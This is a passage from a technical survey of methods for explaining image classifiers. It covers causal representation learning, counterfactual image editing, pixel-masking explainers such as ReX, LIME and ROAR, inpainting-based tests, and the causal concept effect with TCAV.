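The most direct remedy is to train the model with labels for the factors. *FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) gives each factor its own block of coordinates in a VAE and trains the block to predict that factor's label. The method needs a label for every factor and a causal graph specified in advance. It also assumes that no hidden variable influences two factors and that the noise in each factor is not Gaussian. Earlier theory used the noise assumption to determine which of two variables causes the other. Because *FlexCausal* starts with the causal graph, its coordinates correspond to the factors mainly because of the labels.

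On two sets of synthetic scenes, the code matched the true factors with a score of about 98.9 out of 100. On photographs of celebrities' faces, it scored 60.3 for factors related to smiling and 41.6 for factors related to age. An older method, CausalVAE, scored 41.8 for the age factors. The labels may explain part of the drop, because they record gradual properties such as age as yes or no. The assumptions are also harder to defend for photographs. The graph for age treats age and gender as independent causes of baldness and beards, which would be wrong if most of the older people in the collection were men.

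Labelling each image's class takes less work than labelling every factor. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, use two groups of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and split the code into a part common to both groups and a part specific to one. They prove no identifiability theorem but measure how much information leaks between the parts. If nothing leaked, a linear classifier should do no better than chance, 0.5, at guessing the group from the common part. Its accuracy was 0.58 for the brain scans and 0.54 for scans of two retinal diseases, though it could have missed information encoded nonlinearly. The split also only separates what differs between the groups from what does not. If the hospital had scanned its tumour patients on a different machine, the marks of that machine would end up in the same part of the code as the tumour.

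### Paired images and interventions

Pairs of images can replace labels. Suppose we photograph a dog before and after dyeing its fur, with the pose unchanged. Only z₁ changes in the true code, whereas both coordinates change in the rotated code. If other pairs differ only in pose, we can choose the code in which each change affects only one coordinate. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a 2022 result of this kind, in which the factors and their causal graph are recovered from observations made before and after a random intervention. The result doesn't require knowing which factor the intervention changed, but both observations in a pair must share the same noise.

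Such pairs are rare outside simulators, so much of the theory uses separate collections of images, each made under a different intervention. For example, experimenters might make two collections of dog pictures with different proportions of fur colours, leaving pose alone. The ratio of a picture's frequency in one collection to its frequency in the other then depends only on the dog's fur colour. This ratio varies with one coordinate of the true code but with two coordinates of the rotated code. A training method can estimate the ratio from the images and favour codes in which the ratio varies with the fewest coordinates.

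*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions of earlier theorems of this type in causal representation learning (CRL), the field that tries to recover causally related factors from data such as images. Each intervention must change exactly one factor and cut it off from its usual causes. Every factor needs two interventions that differ clearly from each other. The images must be independent samples, and the number of factors must be known. The factors must also determine the image, and no two settings of them can give the same image. Under these assumptions, the theorems guarantee recovery of every factor, up to order and scale.

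Their own theorem allows an intervention to change several factors at once and leave their usual causes in place. The set of changed factors must include all the direct causes of its members, and the interventions must together vary enough to cover the whole set. The guarantee is weaker, because it recovers the set only as a block whose members may be mixed together. If age and hair colour formed such a block, a tester could show that a classifier responds to at least one of them, but not which.

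Acartürk and colleagues tried both approaches on simulated images of a robot arm with six joints. When the images met all the assumptions of the earlier theorems, the method estimated the joint angles about as well as a system trained on roughly 6,500 labelled poses. The method used labels only to convert its coordinates into angles. Its typical error was still about 7 degrees for the best joint and 27 for the worst. A harder test used videos in which several joints moved together, which violates even the weaker theorem's assumptions. When the model had 32 coordinates, those reserved for the joints accounted for 61% of the variation in the angles, compared with 23% when the model was trained only to reconstruct images.

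In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) reduce the number of interventions required, proving that a logarithmic number is enough even if each changes several unknown factors. They also give guarantees for finite samples. Their result recovers a "mixing matrix", which means that the factors combine linearly to produce the data. Factors do not combine linearly in photographs, where one object can hide another.

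Factors are even harder to recover from real photographs. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test around a tunnel containing a coloured lamp, two rotating polarisers and a camera. The five factors were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. An ordinary network trained with labels recovered all five, so the photographs contained enough information to identify them. Gamella and colleagues then tried one method from each of three families of causal representation learning, and none recovered the factors consistently. The method based on interventions was given 60,000 images, and its factors had an average correlation of 0.285 with the true ones, compared with 0.891 when a noise-free simulator generated the images. Gamella and colleagues attribute the difference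 to noise in the real images, because the method assumes that the factors determine the image exactly. The other two methods performed poorly even on simulated data. The robot images of 2026 also came from a simulator, so results on them don't show whether newer methods would work on the tunnel photographs.

### Sparse connections between concepts

Most photographs used to train large image generators do not show the result of an intervention, but many have captions. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) combine captions with a principle they call causal minimality, which means choosing the simplest causal model that explains the data. They arrange concepts in levels, with parts such as wheels below wholes such as cars, and treat each whole as an effect of its parts.

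The theorem's main condition is that each part belongs to some set of wholes that have only that part in common. For example, if cars and wheelbarrows share only wheels, comparing them isolates the wheel. The image must also contain full information about the concepts, the parts must respond in sufficiently different ways when the whole changes, and the learned model must not have more connections than the true one. Under these conditions, the learned model recovers every concept separately. The proof uses the captions to identify the most abstract level, then uses each level to identify the one below it. The model cannot separate concepts that always occur together, so if every knight in the data rides a horse, it learns "knight and horse" as one concept.

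Kong and colleagues applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. They trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activity with a few active features at a time, at three stages of denoising. Strengthening a feature from an early, noisy stage changed a cat's entire face, while strengthening one from a late stage changed only the eyes.

These edits show that the features give useful control, but not that they are the concepts in the theorem, because nobody knows the true concepts behind Stable Diffusion's images. The sparsity condition is about the number of connections in the true graph, and the autoencoders only approximate it by limiting how many features may be active. The researchers choose that limit. With too many active features, the graph became dense and hard to interpret, and with too few it could no longer account for the cat's face.

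### Why realistic images do not guarantee correct interventions

A generator whose coordinates match the true factors can still be wrong about what happens when a factor changes. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observations almost never determine what an intervention would do, and interventions almost never determine what would have happened in a particular case. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) extended this to images in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, proving that observed images, even with correct factor labels, almost never determine how an image would have looked if a factor had been different.

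In their example, 40% of the old people in a set of face photographs have grey hair, as do 20% of the young people. An editor takes a picture of a young man without grey hair and makes him old. How likely is his hair to turn grey? The paper constructs three causal models that all produce the same photographs and labels:

| How hair colour arises | Chance that his hair turns grey |
| --- | --- |
| Age affects hair, and separate chance events decide the colour in youth and in old age | 0.4 |
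| Age affects hair, and anyone who is grey when young would also be grey when old | 0.25 |
| A hidden variable affects both age and hair, and age itself has no effect on hair | 0 |

A generator that fits the photographs perfectly could give any of these answers. A causal graph with an arrow from age to hair rules out the last model but not the other two. Pan and Bareinboim prove that the distribution of edited images cannot be identified even with the graph.

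Factors that nobody has labelled cause a similar problem. Suppose half the people of each age in the photographs smile. A model in which age has no effect on smiling fits these photographs exactly as well as one in which ageing a person always reverses whether they smile. But an editor based on the second model would remove the smile from a smiling face whenever it made the person older.

Pan and Bareinboim offer a partial remedy: they let the user name the features that matter and require the editor to stay within the range of answers that the data and graph allow. For the young man's hair, this range is 0.25 to 0.5. Stronger assumptions can narrow it to one value. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes a result that makes counterfactuals identifiable if there is no hidden confounding and each factor always rises with its own noise term. For hair, the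 same idea means that ageing never makes a grey person's hair dark again, which gives 0.25.

Many image editors have no causal model. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) criticizes editors that follow text instructions for this lack, because without a causal model they cannot guarantee that the effects of a change carry over to other attributes. Newer methods may also rely on an unproven separation. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), one part of the code carries the edit and another preserves pose, layout and texture, but the paper calls this division "empirical, not an orthogonality guarantee".

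### What remains certain when the tester runs the classifier

The tester can run the classifier on any picture a generator produces and read the score exactly. Only the description of the picture, such as "the same man, but older", may be wrong.

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to faces with grey hair and 0.3 to all others. If young men without grey hair were old, their average score would rise by 0.2, 0.125 and 0 under the three causal models respectively. A tester can also generate four images of the same man, young and old, with and without grey hair. Comparing their scores shows that hair colour affects the score and age does not, whichever causal model is true. The causal model only determines how often ageing would change one of these images into another. A tester needs it to estimate how the score would differ if this man were older, but not to find out whether the classifier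 uses grey hair.

Comparing the four pictures requires the generator to keep everything else the same. Explanation methods often rely on an assumption to achieve this. For example, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025), which separates factors with a VAE much as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues do, assumes that the factors that cause the output are independent of the spurious ones. In confounded data these factors are correlated, which is when a tester most needs to tell them apart.

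A person can recover some of the missing information by looking at the images. If they raise u₁ in the rotated code, they will see both the fur colour and the pose change. They can then lower u₂ by the same amount to cancel the change in pose and vary fur colour alone. They would also notice if a smile vanished when a face was aged, but they would probably miss a faint texture that the generator added to every aged face. If the classifier responded to that texture, they would attribute the effect to age.

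## Experiments that mask or fill in pixels

Masking pixels requires a filler colour and a way to rerun the classifier, but no generator or list of factors. Choosing which pixels to mask is hard because an ordinary photograph has too many sets of pixels to test them all. ReX, a program by Chockler and colleagues, searches for a small set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to return the original label when filler covers the rest of the image.

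### How ReX finds a sufficient set of pixels

ReX first scores every pixel by its approximate responsibility for the label and then uses the scores to pick out a sufficient set. Chockler and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles. Each is a superpixel, meaning a group of pixels that the program masks or keeps as one unit.
2. Run the classifier on the combinations of visible and masked superpixels. There are 15 with at least one superpixel visible, and one of these is the original image, so 14 need testing.
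3. Give each superpixel a responsibility. A superpixel that produces the label by itself gets 1. If the label needs both rectangles on the left, each gets 1/2.
4. Take the smallest combination that kept the label, cut its superpixels into four again and repeat the test. If the label needs two superpixels together, keep one visible while subdividing the other, then swap them.
5. Stop when a superpixel has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same responsibility. Share each superpixel's responsibility equally among its pixels.
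6. Do all this from 20 random starting cuts and average the results into one map.
7. Mask the whole image, then reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original label.

The random restarts matter because a single cut may not help locate the decisive pixels. If those pixels are in the middle of the image, each of the four rectangles may contain an essential part of them, and all four then have the same responsibility.

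Chockler and colleagues illustrate the process with a photograph of a bus partly hidden by a person. After one start, the map was crude. With more starts it developed a peak on each side of the person, and after 100 the peak around the rear tyre was clearly higher. The rear tyre alone was enough for ResNet50 to return "bus". ReX also found a set around the front tyre, but that set also needed a sliver of the rear tyre.

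The final set of pixels is always sufficient for the label, because ReX has just run the classifier on it, but it may include pixels that are not needed. The search also assumes that decisive pixels lie in superpixels that matter as a whole. An image designed to fool the classifier might violate this assumption, although Chockler and colleagues say they have not seen this in practice.

### LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP

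LIME is one of three older programs that also mask parts of an image and record how the output changes. It first uses a separate segmentation algorithm to group neighbouring pixels of similar colour or texture into superpixels. It then masks random selections of superpixels, records the classifier's scores, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible. This model's weights serve as the explanation. If a superpixel contains both relevant and irrelevant parts of the image, LIME can't separate them. Chockler and colleagues cite a study of brain scans in which LIME did poorly because the segments had no medical meaning.

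RISE covers the image with many random masks, so it needs no segmentation. A pixel's importance is the classifier's average score over the masked images in which that pixel is visible. KernelSHAP uses LIME's framework to estimate Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the input features.

These programs mask at random, whereas ReX uses the result of each test to choose the next masks. They also return only a saliency map, which scores each pixel's importance but does not show how many of the highest-scoring pixels would be enough to produce the label.

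### The 2026 evaluation

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with these three programs and several others on three classifiers. Two of them, ResNet50 and ConvNext, are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. The third is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combines information across the tokens.

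The images came from four collections. ImageNet contains photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. VOC2012 and ECSSD include hand-drawn outlines of the objects. The researchers made the fourth, "Photobombing", by pasting patches onto ImageNet photographs in places where the patches did not change the label.

To compare the programs, the researchers applied the last step of ReX to every map, revealing the top-ranked pixels until the classifier gave the original label again, and recorded how much of the image this took. They also used two standard tests. The insertion test starts from a blank image, adds pixels in the order given by the map and plots the classifier's confidence in the original label. A larger area under the curve is better because it means the confidence rises early. The deletion test removes pixels from the full image in the same order, and a smaller area is better.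 The researchers divided all confidences by the confidence for the whole image, so an insertion score can exceed 1 when a partly revealed image gets a higher confidence than the complete one.

The results on ImageNet were as follows. The table includes Grad-CAM, which is not a masking method but reads the network's internal layers.

| Program | ResNet50: share of image needed | ResNet50: insertion | ViT: share of image needed | ViT: insertion | ConvNext: share of image needed | ConvNext: insertion |
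| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 16.9% | 0.69 | 2.9% | 0.88 |
| LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 22.5% | 0.73 | 4.9% | 0.82 |
| RISE | 10.3% | 0.89 | 33.6% | 0.60 | 6.2% | 0.81 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.25 | 54.8% | 0.35 | 43.6% | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 1.01 | 62.8% | 0.29 | 3.4% | 0.86 |

In an image 224 pixels wide, 3.3% is about the area of a square 41 pixels wide. ReX needed the smallest share of the image in all twelve combinations of collection and classifier. This result is impressive, but this measure is also the closest to what ReX was built to do. LIME beat ReX on insertion in all four collections with the ViT classifier.

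KernelSHAP's maps seem to have been close to useless. If a map ranks pixels at random, the insertion and deletion tests use the same kinds of partly masked images and should give about the same score. KernelSHAP scored 0.25 and 0.26 on ResNet50, and the two scores were just as close on the other classifiers. Chockler and colleagues suspect that the method doesn't suit images, but they ran every program on its default settings, which may also explain the result.

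Comparisons with the object outlines gave mixed results. With ResNet50 on VOC2012, 64% of the average ReX set lay inside the outlined object, compared with 30% for LIME. On ECSSD, Grad-CAM (67%) and LIME (65%) did slightly better than ReX (62%). On the Photobombing images, 97% of the ReX set lay outside the pasted patch, compared with 89% for LIME. The comparison with outlines assumes that the classifier relies on the object. If it relied on the background, an accurate map would get a low score.

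### Why a good map can fail the deletion test

ReX did not do especially well on the deletion test, where lower scores are better. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, it scored 0.34, while GradientSHAP, a method based on the network's gradients, scored 0.10. Chockler and colleagues object to the test because it assumes that an image contains only one explanation.

For the four-pixel classifier from earlier, which needs either p₁ and p₂ or p₃ and p₄, no ranking of the pixels is best for both the insertion and deletion tests. If a map ranks them p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄, the label appears after two insertions, which is the best possible result, but it disappears only after three deletions, because removing p₁ and p₂ leaves the other pair intact. If the map ranks them p₁, p₃, p₂, p₄, the label disappears after two deletions but appears only after three insertions.

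Chockler and colleagues found the same pattern in a photograph of a starfish. ReX's map had an excellent insertion score of 0.97 but a deletion score of 0.32. The map had four peaks, each yielding a set of pixels sufficient for the label "starfish", so the classifier's confidence could not collapse until the test had removed pixels from all four. The map for a photograph of a bison had a single peak and a deletion score of 0.1.

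To get a low deletion score on the starfish, a map would have to damage all four explanations early, for example by scattering its top pixels across the image. GradientSHAP's maps fit this description. They had excellent deletion scores, but 29% of the image had to be revealed, starting with the top-ranked pixels, to bring back the label. The deletion test measures how quickly removing the top-ranked pixels destroys the label, which differs from how well the ranking identifies a compact set of pixels sufficient for the label.

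### How pixel sets differ between classifiers

Kelly and Chockler extended ReX to find sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary. Their program selects pixels in the order ReX ranks them and keeps two versions of the image, one that shows only the selected pixels and one that hides only those pixels. It stops when the first version gets the label with the required confidence and the second does not. It can then add more pixels until the confidence matches that of the full image.

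The experiment used ResNet50, a small convolutional network called MobileNet and a transformer called Swin. On average, about 4% of the image was enough to produce the label when the program followed ReX's ranking, and about 14% when it followed LIME's. With Grad-CAM's ranking, it took about 2,600 pixels on ResNet50 but over 30,000 on Swin. Matching the original confidence took much more of the image, 53% with ReX's ranking and 54% with LIME's.

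The label a classifier gives after masking can also be informative. When Kelly and Chockler hid the sufficient and necessary set of pixels in a photograph of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 changed its label to "guenon", another monkey. The hidden pixels covered the muzzle, so the classifier apparently used the muzzle to tell the two kinds apart and could still recognise a monkey from the remaining pixels.

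In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used ReX to compare 15 classifiers from five families on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The average sufficient set covered 5.4% of the image for EVA Giant, a transformer with over a billion parameters, 5.0% and 6.5% for the two largest ConvNext models, and about 24% for the older Inception networks. When a classifier got the label wrong, its sets were larger by about 2.6% of the image. All the best models mistook one grey fox for a hyena, and none of their sets included the fox's black-tipped tail, which people use to identify it.

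The sets also tended to be in different places. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no pixels. The coefficient ranged from 0.14 to 0.30 between the best models of each family.

These numbers may overstate how different the classifiers are. The lowest overlap was between EVA Giant, whose sets averaged 5.4% of the image, and an Inception network, whose sets averaged 23%. Even if the Inception set contained every pixel in the EVA set, sets of these sizes would have a Dice coefficient of only 0.38. Many images also contain several sufficient sets, and the study compared only the top-ranked one for each classifier. If two classifiers could both recognise a bus from either tyre, but ReX ranked a different tyre first for each, the compared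 sets would not overlap.

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, and worry that large models use too little of the image. But they also note that nearly every image ReX tests is unlike the training images, and that set size may indicate how well a classifier handles such images. A classifier that handles the filler poorly needs more of the photograph to return the right label. Inception's large sets might therefore reflect how it responds to the filler more than what it uses in an ordinary photograph.

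### When the classifier responds to the mask

The main objection to masking is that the mask itself may change the classifier's output. A classifier learns from ordinary photographs, and its training doesn't determine how it should respond to a dog behind a grid of black squares. If the output changes, the cause may be the loss of the dog's ear or the addition of the squares.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how black squares affect a classifier's labels by blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recording ResNet50's output. With half the patches blacked out, the labels were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which the black squares resemble. Labels changed quickly even when the experimenters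 removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to what was in the picture.

The bias also affected LIME. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet50 with eight filler colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. The regions matched hardly more than random ones would. When they then masked the top regions to see how fast the label changed, LIME's map for ResNet50 did no better than a random map or a map made for a different network.

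A transformer allows cleaner removal because it takes a set of patches as input and can run without some of them. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches from a ViT, it usually predicted the same label or a related one, and LIME's maps clearly beat random ones. Dropping patches requires access to the network's internals, so a tester who can only send in images can't do it. Retraining ResNet50 on images with half the patches blacked out also removed most of the bias, but the tester is then examining a different network.

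These results seem to conflict with ReX, which finds that ResNet50 can recognise most photographs with about 97% of the pixels masked. But ReX searches for masks that leave the label intact, whereas Jain and colleagues removed patches in orders they had fixed beforehand. The shape of the mask may matter too, since a photograph covered in scattered black squares looks more like a crossword than one reduced to a single visible region on a plain background. The two teams also used different trained copies of ResNet50, which may differ in how well they classify masked images.

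In masking experiments, claims that a set of pixels is sufficient for a label are safer than claims that it is necessary, because the filler that replaces masked pixels can itself affect the classifier. If masking a region removes the label, either the region mattered or the filler pushed the classifier toward another label, and the test doesn't distinguish the two. If the label survives, the visible pixels produced it despite the filler, unless the filler itself favors that label. Running the classifier on the filler alone partly checks for this. The size of a sufficient set remains doubtful, because some of its pixels may be needed only to outweigh the filler.

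### Retraining after removal

An earlier way to test whether a classifier fails because altered images have lost information or because they are unfamiliar was to retrain it on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet50 trained on unaltered images fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a ResNet50 trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for the labels was therefore still present, and the first network had failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

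ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a test of saliency maps. The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains new networks on the modified images and measures their accuracy. If the top-ranked pixels were the informative ones, accuracy should fall sharply.

To check the idea, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information, and ranked the 12 useless ones as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they had removed all 12.

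On photographs, three popular methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) were no better than random selection at finding informative pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy maps, clearly did better.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a basic limitation of ROAR, which is that the retrained network is not the one the map was supposed to explain. Suppose the original classifier recognises buses only by their tyres. A correct map marks the tyres, but once these are removed the new network can learn to use the windows, so its accuracy hardly falls and the map appears wrong. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) also warns that ROAR can misjudge maps when features are correlated. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing many levels of pixel removal, which would show a sudden drop in accuracy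 once all the redundant information had gone.

Later work found that ROAR also favours certain shapes. In 2021, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reported that smoothing one method's maps improved their ROAR results on a set of small images. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this more thoroughly by blurring the maps from many methods without using the classifier or the images. Such blurring can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant designed to avoid retraining.

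The reason seems to be that neighbouring pixels contain much the same information. Song and colleagues randomly removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels, because the remaining neighbours contained much of the missing information, and 28% when they removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither choice of pixels depended on the classifier, but the rectangle would score far better as an explanation under ROAR.

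They also give an example with two pixels, each black or white at random, in which the label is the colour of the first pixel. A map that always marks the first pixel gets a perfect ROAR score, even for a classifier that relies on the second. This is because ROAR measures how much information about the true label the marked pixels contained, and the original classifier may not have used that information. Hooker and colleagues' 2018 ranking of methods is therefore weak evidence about which maps are faithful. The problem doesn't affect their demonstration that an ordinary network collapses on altered images, which doesn't depend on any map.

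### Filling the gap with a generative model

Instead of retraining the classifier, a tester can make the altered images look more like photographs. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replaced the fixed filler with an inpainter, which is a generator that invents plausible content for a missing region from what surrounds it. They wanted to know what the classifier would predict without seeing a region r, and defined this as an average over everything that could plausibly be there:

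P(c | visible pixels) = average of P(c | visible pixels, x_r), with x_r drawn from P(x_r | visible pixels)

Here c is the class, and x_r is a possible content for the region. The true distribution of possible contents is unknown, so the method uses samples from the inpainter instead.

FIDO gives every pixel a probability of being dropped, initially one half. It samples many masks from these probabilities, fills the dropped pixels with an inpainting model, runs the classifier on the results and adjusts the probabilities. The final probabilities form the saliency map. FIDO can search for the smallest region whose replacement removes the label, or for the smallest region that preserves the label when the inpainting model redraws the rest.

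Chang and colleagues found more stray marks in the maps when they searched for regions whose replacement removed the label than when they searched for regions whose preservation kept it. They suspect the first search is too easy, because any change that favours one of the other 999 classes can remove the label. They therefore used the second search for most of their experiments. It produced more compact maps with a good inpainter than with grey, blurred or noisy fillers, and less of each map fell outside a box drawn around the object.

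They also removed pixels in order of importance and filled the holes with their best inpainter. FIDO needed fewer pixels to lower the classifier's score than methods with simple fillers did. They concede that using the same inpainter for the method and the test may have helped FIDO, but versions of FIDO with two other ways of generating the filler also beat the methods with simple fillers in this test.

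Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2020), added an inpainter to three existing methods, including LIME and one that slides a grey patch across the image. In one example, ResNet50 gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.83 for the correct class. The probability fell to 0.003 when LIME greyed out parts of the background and left the car visible, but was 0.90 when the inpainter filled the same parts with plausible scenery. A tester using the grey filler would have concluded that the background was essential.

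The same thing happened on a larger scale when ResNet50 classified 100,000 images that LIME had partly greyed out. It labelled about a fifth of them "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes. Blurring, by contrast, may remove too little. After Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the bird out of 1,000 photographs, another classifier still named the species correctly in 26% of them. The figure was 13% with grey filler, which leaves a bird-shaped silhouette, and 9% with inpainting.

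Inpainting improved the maps modestly. The researchers drew a box around the highlighted area of each map and counted how often the box failed to match the object's true position. Inpainting lowered LIME's error from 28.1% to 26.6% and the sliding patch's from 41.9% to 39.0%. It also improved deletion scores, although the deletion test masks pixels with a fixed value and so has the flaw that inpainting is meant to fix. LIME's maps became more consistent when the researchers changed the random seed, as one would expect if fewer of its samples were nonsensical. They still varied, and ordinary LIME was often more consistent on photographs of birds and medium-sized objects.

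Chang and colleagues favored searching for regions that preserve the label when the rest of the image is replaced. This requires the inpainter to generate a whole background from the object alone, which it was not trained to do, and it tended to add feathers and beaks to the background. Agarwal and Nguyen instead searched for regions whose replacement removes the label, because removing an object and continuing the background is much closer to what inpainters learn to do. Their best method located objects with an error of 24.0%, compared with 27.9% for FIDO. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the search direction may not explain the whole gap. A better inpainter might also change the result.

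Inpainting tests also treat a region as important only if it contains something that the classifier uses and that the surroundings do not already reveal. A better inpainter would not remove this limitation, because it comes from the definition of importance. When Agarwal and Nguyen's sliding patch covered part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car from what was still visible. The probability stayed at 0.84, whereas a grey patch had lowered it to 0.39. The classifier may well have been using the covered part, but the inpainter put it back. If a cat's face is visible except for one ear, a good inpainter will fill in an ear, and the test will give the ear little importance, however much the classifier depends on it.

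An inpainter also reintroduces the correlations in its training data, as Goyal and colleagues warned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) finds no consensus on the best way to erase part of an image. It recommends inpainting and blurring, though Agarwal and Nguyen's results on bird images give reason for caution about blurring.

### Is a masked image a fair test?

Chockler and colleagues' defence of pixel independence can also be used against the main objection, since they argue that a partly covered image is still a valid image. Objects in real photographs often block the view of other objects, and a classifier has to deal with this. If ResNet50 calls a masked flatworm a crossword puzzle, someone who plans to rely on it may want to know. Kelly and colleagues similarly treat a classifier's response to masked images as a sign of its robustness.

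This reply is good if the question is how the classifier behaves when something blocks part of the scene. It works best for small masks, since a photograph with one covered corner is still much like an ordinary photograph. It is less convincing for the images on which ReX bases its sufficient sets, because a uniform filler covers about 97% of the scene and few cameras will ever produce such a picture.

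The reply also doesn't establish why the classifier labelled the original photograph as it did. If a tyre alone produces the label "bus", the classifier can recognise a bus by its tyre, but it might still have relied mostly on the windows when they were visible. To explain the original label from the masked image, we must assume that the classifier treats the tyre in much the same way in both images. In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example, revealing a few more of the ladybug's own pixels changed the label from "ladybug" to "newt", which shows that the effect of some pixels can depend heavily on which others are visible.

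A tester can check how much a result depends on the filler by repeating the search with other colours, an unrelated image or an inpainter. A set of pixels that is sufficient with every filler is better evidence than one that is sufficient only with grey. Kelly and colleagues used a single filler for all 15 classifiers, and they note that different models may be sensitive to different kinds of unfamiliar image. The ranking of the classifiers by set size might change with another filler.

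## Controlled experiments in which a factor's true effect is known

Changing a single factor, such as the colour of a dog's fur, can answer questions that masking leaves open. Methods for doing this are hard to check on photographs, because nobody knows the factor's true effect. Researchers therefore test them on images they can redraw exactly, such as coloured bars, handwritten digits and computer-rendered scenes.

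### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect (CaCE) of a factor C on a classifier f as

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is the image, C is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and E is the average over images. To compute the effect, a tester makes two versions of each image that differ only in C, subtracts the score without the factor from the score with it, and averages the differences. If the average "bicycle" score is 0.70 for street scenes with a car and 0.68 for the same scenes without the car, the effect of cars on that score is 0.02.

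The definition assumes that the tester can change one concept without changing the others. The effect also depends on the process that generates the images. A car pasted into a photograph casts no shadow on the road, so a classifier might respond to it differently than to a car parked there.

Without the do-operators, the formula becomes E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0], which compares images that happen to contain the factor with images that don't. Goyal and colleagues use this difference as a baseline because it includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany the factor.

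### Coloured bars and TCAV

In their simplest experiment, each image contains one red or green bar, and a network learns to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Since the researchers draw the images themselves, they can recolour any bar without changing its position or width.

In one experiment, 90% of the horizontal bars were red, but only 10% of the vertical ones were. A network could therefore classify the bars' orientation correctly in 90% of the images from colour alone. With enough training data, however, the network learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change its prediction. The true effect of colour was therefore zero, yet TCAV, a widely used method for measuring the importance of concepts, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0.

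TCAV stands for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. It works on a network's activations, which are the numbers that one of its layers computes from an image. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the first two steps below, and Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, give the formula for the rest:

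1. Collect images that show the concept and random images for comparison, and record the activations for both.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each test image, calculate whether a small step in this direction would raise the score of the class.
4. Report the share of test images for which it would.

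TCAV can indicate that colour affects a network's output when it doesn't. Suppose a layer has just two activations, one for how horizontal the bar is and one for how red it is. The score for "horizontal" equals the first activation, so the network ignores colour. If half the red examples are horizontal and half are vertical, the concept vector for red is (0, 1). A step in this direction leaves the score unchanged, and TCAV returns 0. If most red examples are horizontal, the linear classifier may use orientation as well as colour to recognise them, giving a vector such as (0.3, 0.95). A step in that direction raises the score for every image, and TCAV returns 1.0.

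The score would also be 1.0 if the first number were 0.001, because TCAV counts how many scores rise and ignores by how much. *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that this all-or-nothing count can make the results vary widely, and replaces it with a smooth function that accounts for the size of the change. This does not remove the correlation, though. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the general problem that a concept's score includes the contribution of any concepts correlated with it. A tester could choose red examples with balanced orientations, but would have to do the same for background, size, lighting and anything else that might be correlated with the concept.

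### Estimating the effect with a VAE

When the researchers cannot redraw an image exactly, they use the conditional VAE described earlier to estimate the effect in two ways. For the decoder estimate, they generate two images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without, and compare the classifier's scores. For the encoder-decoder estimate, they use the encoder to compute a real image's code and the decoder to redraw the image with the concept switched, then compare the redrawn image's score with the original's. Only the second method can explain particular images, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

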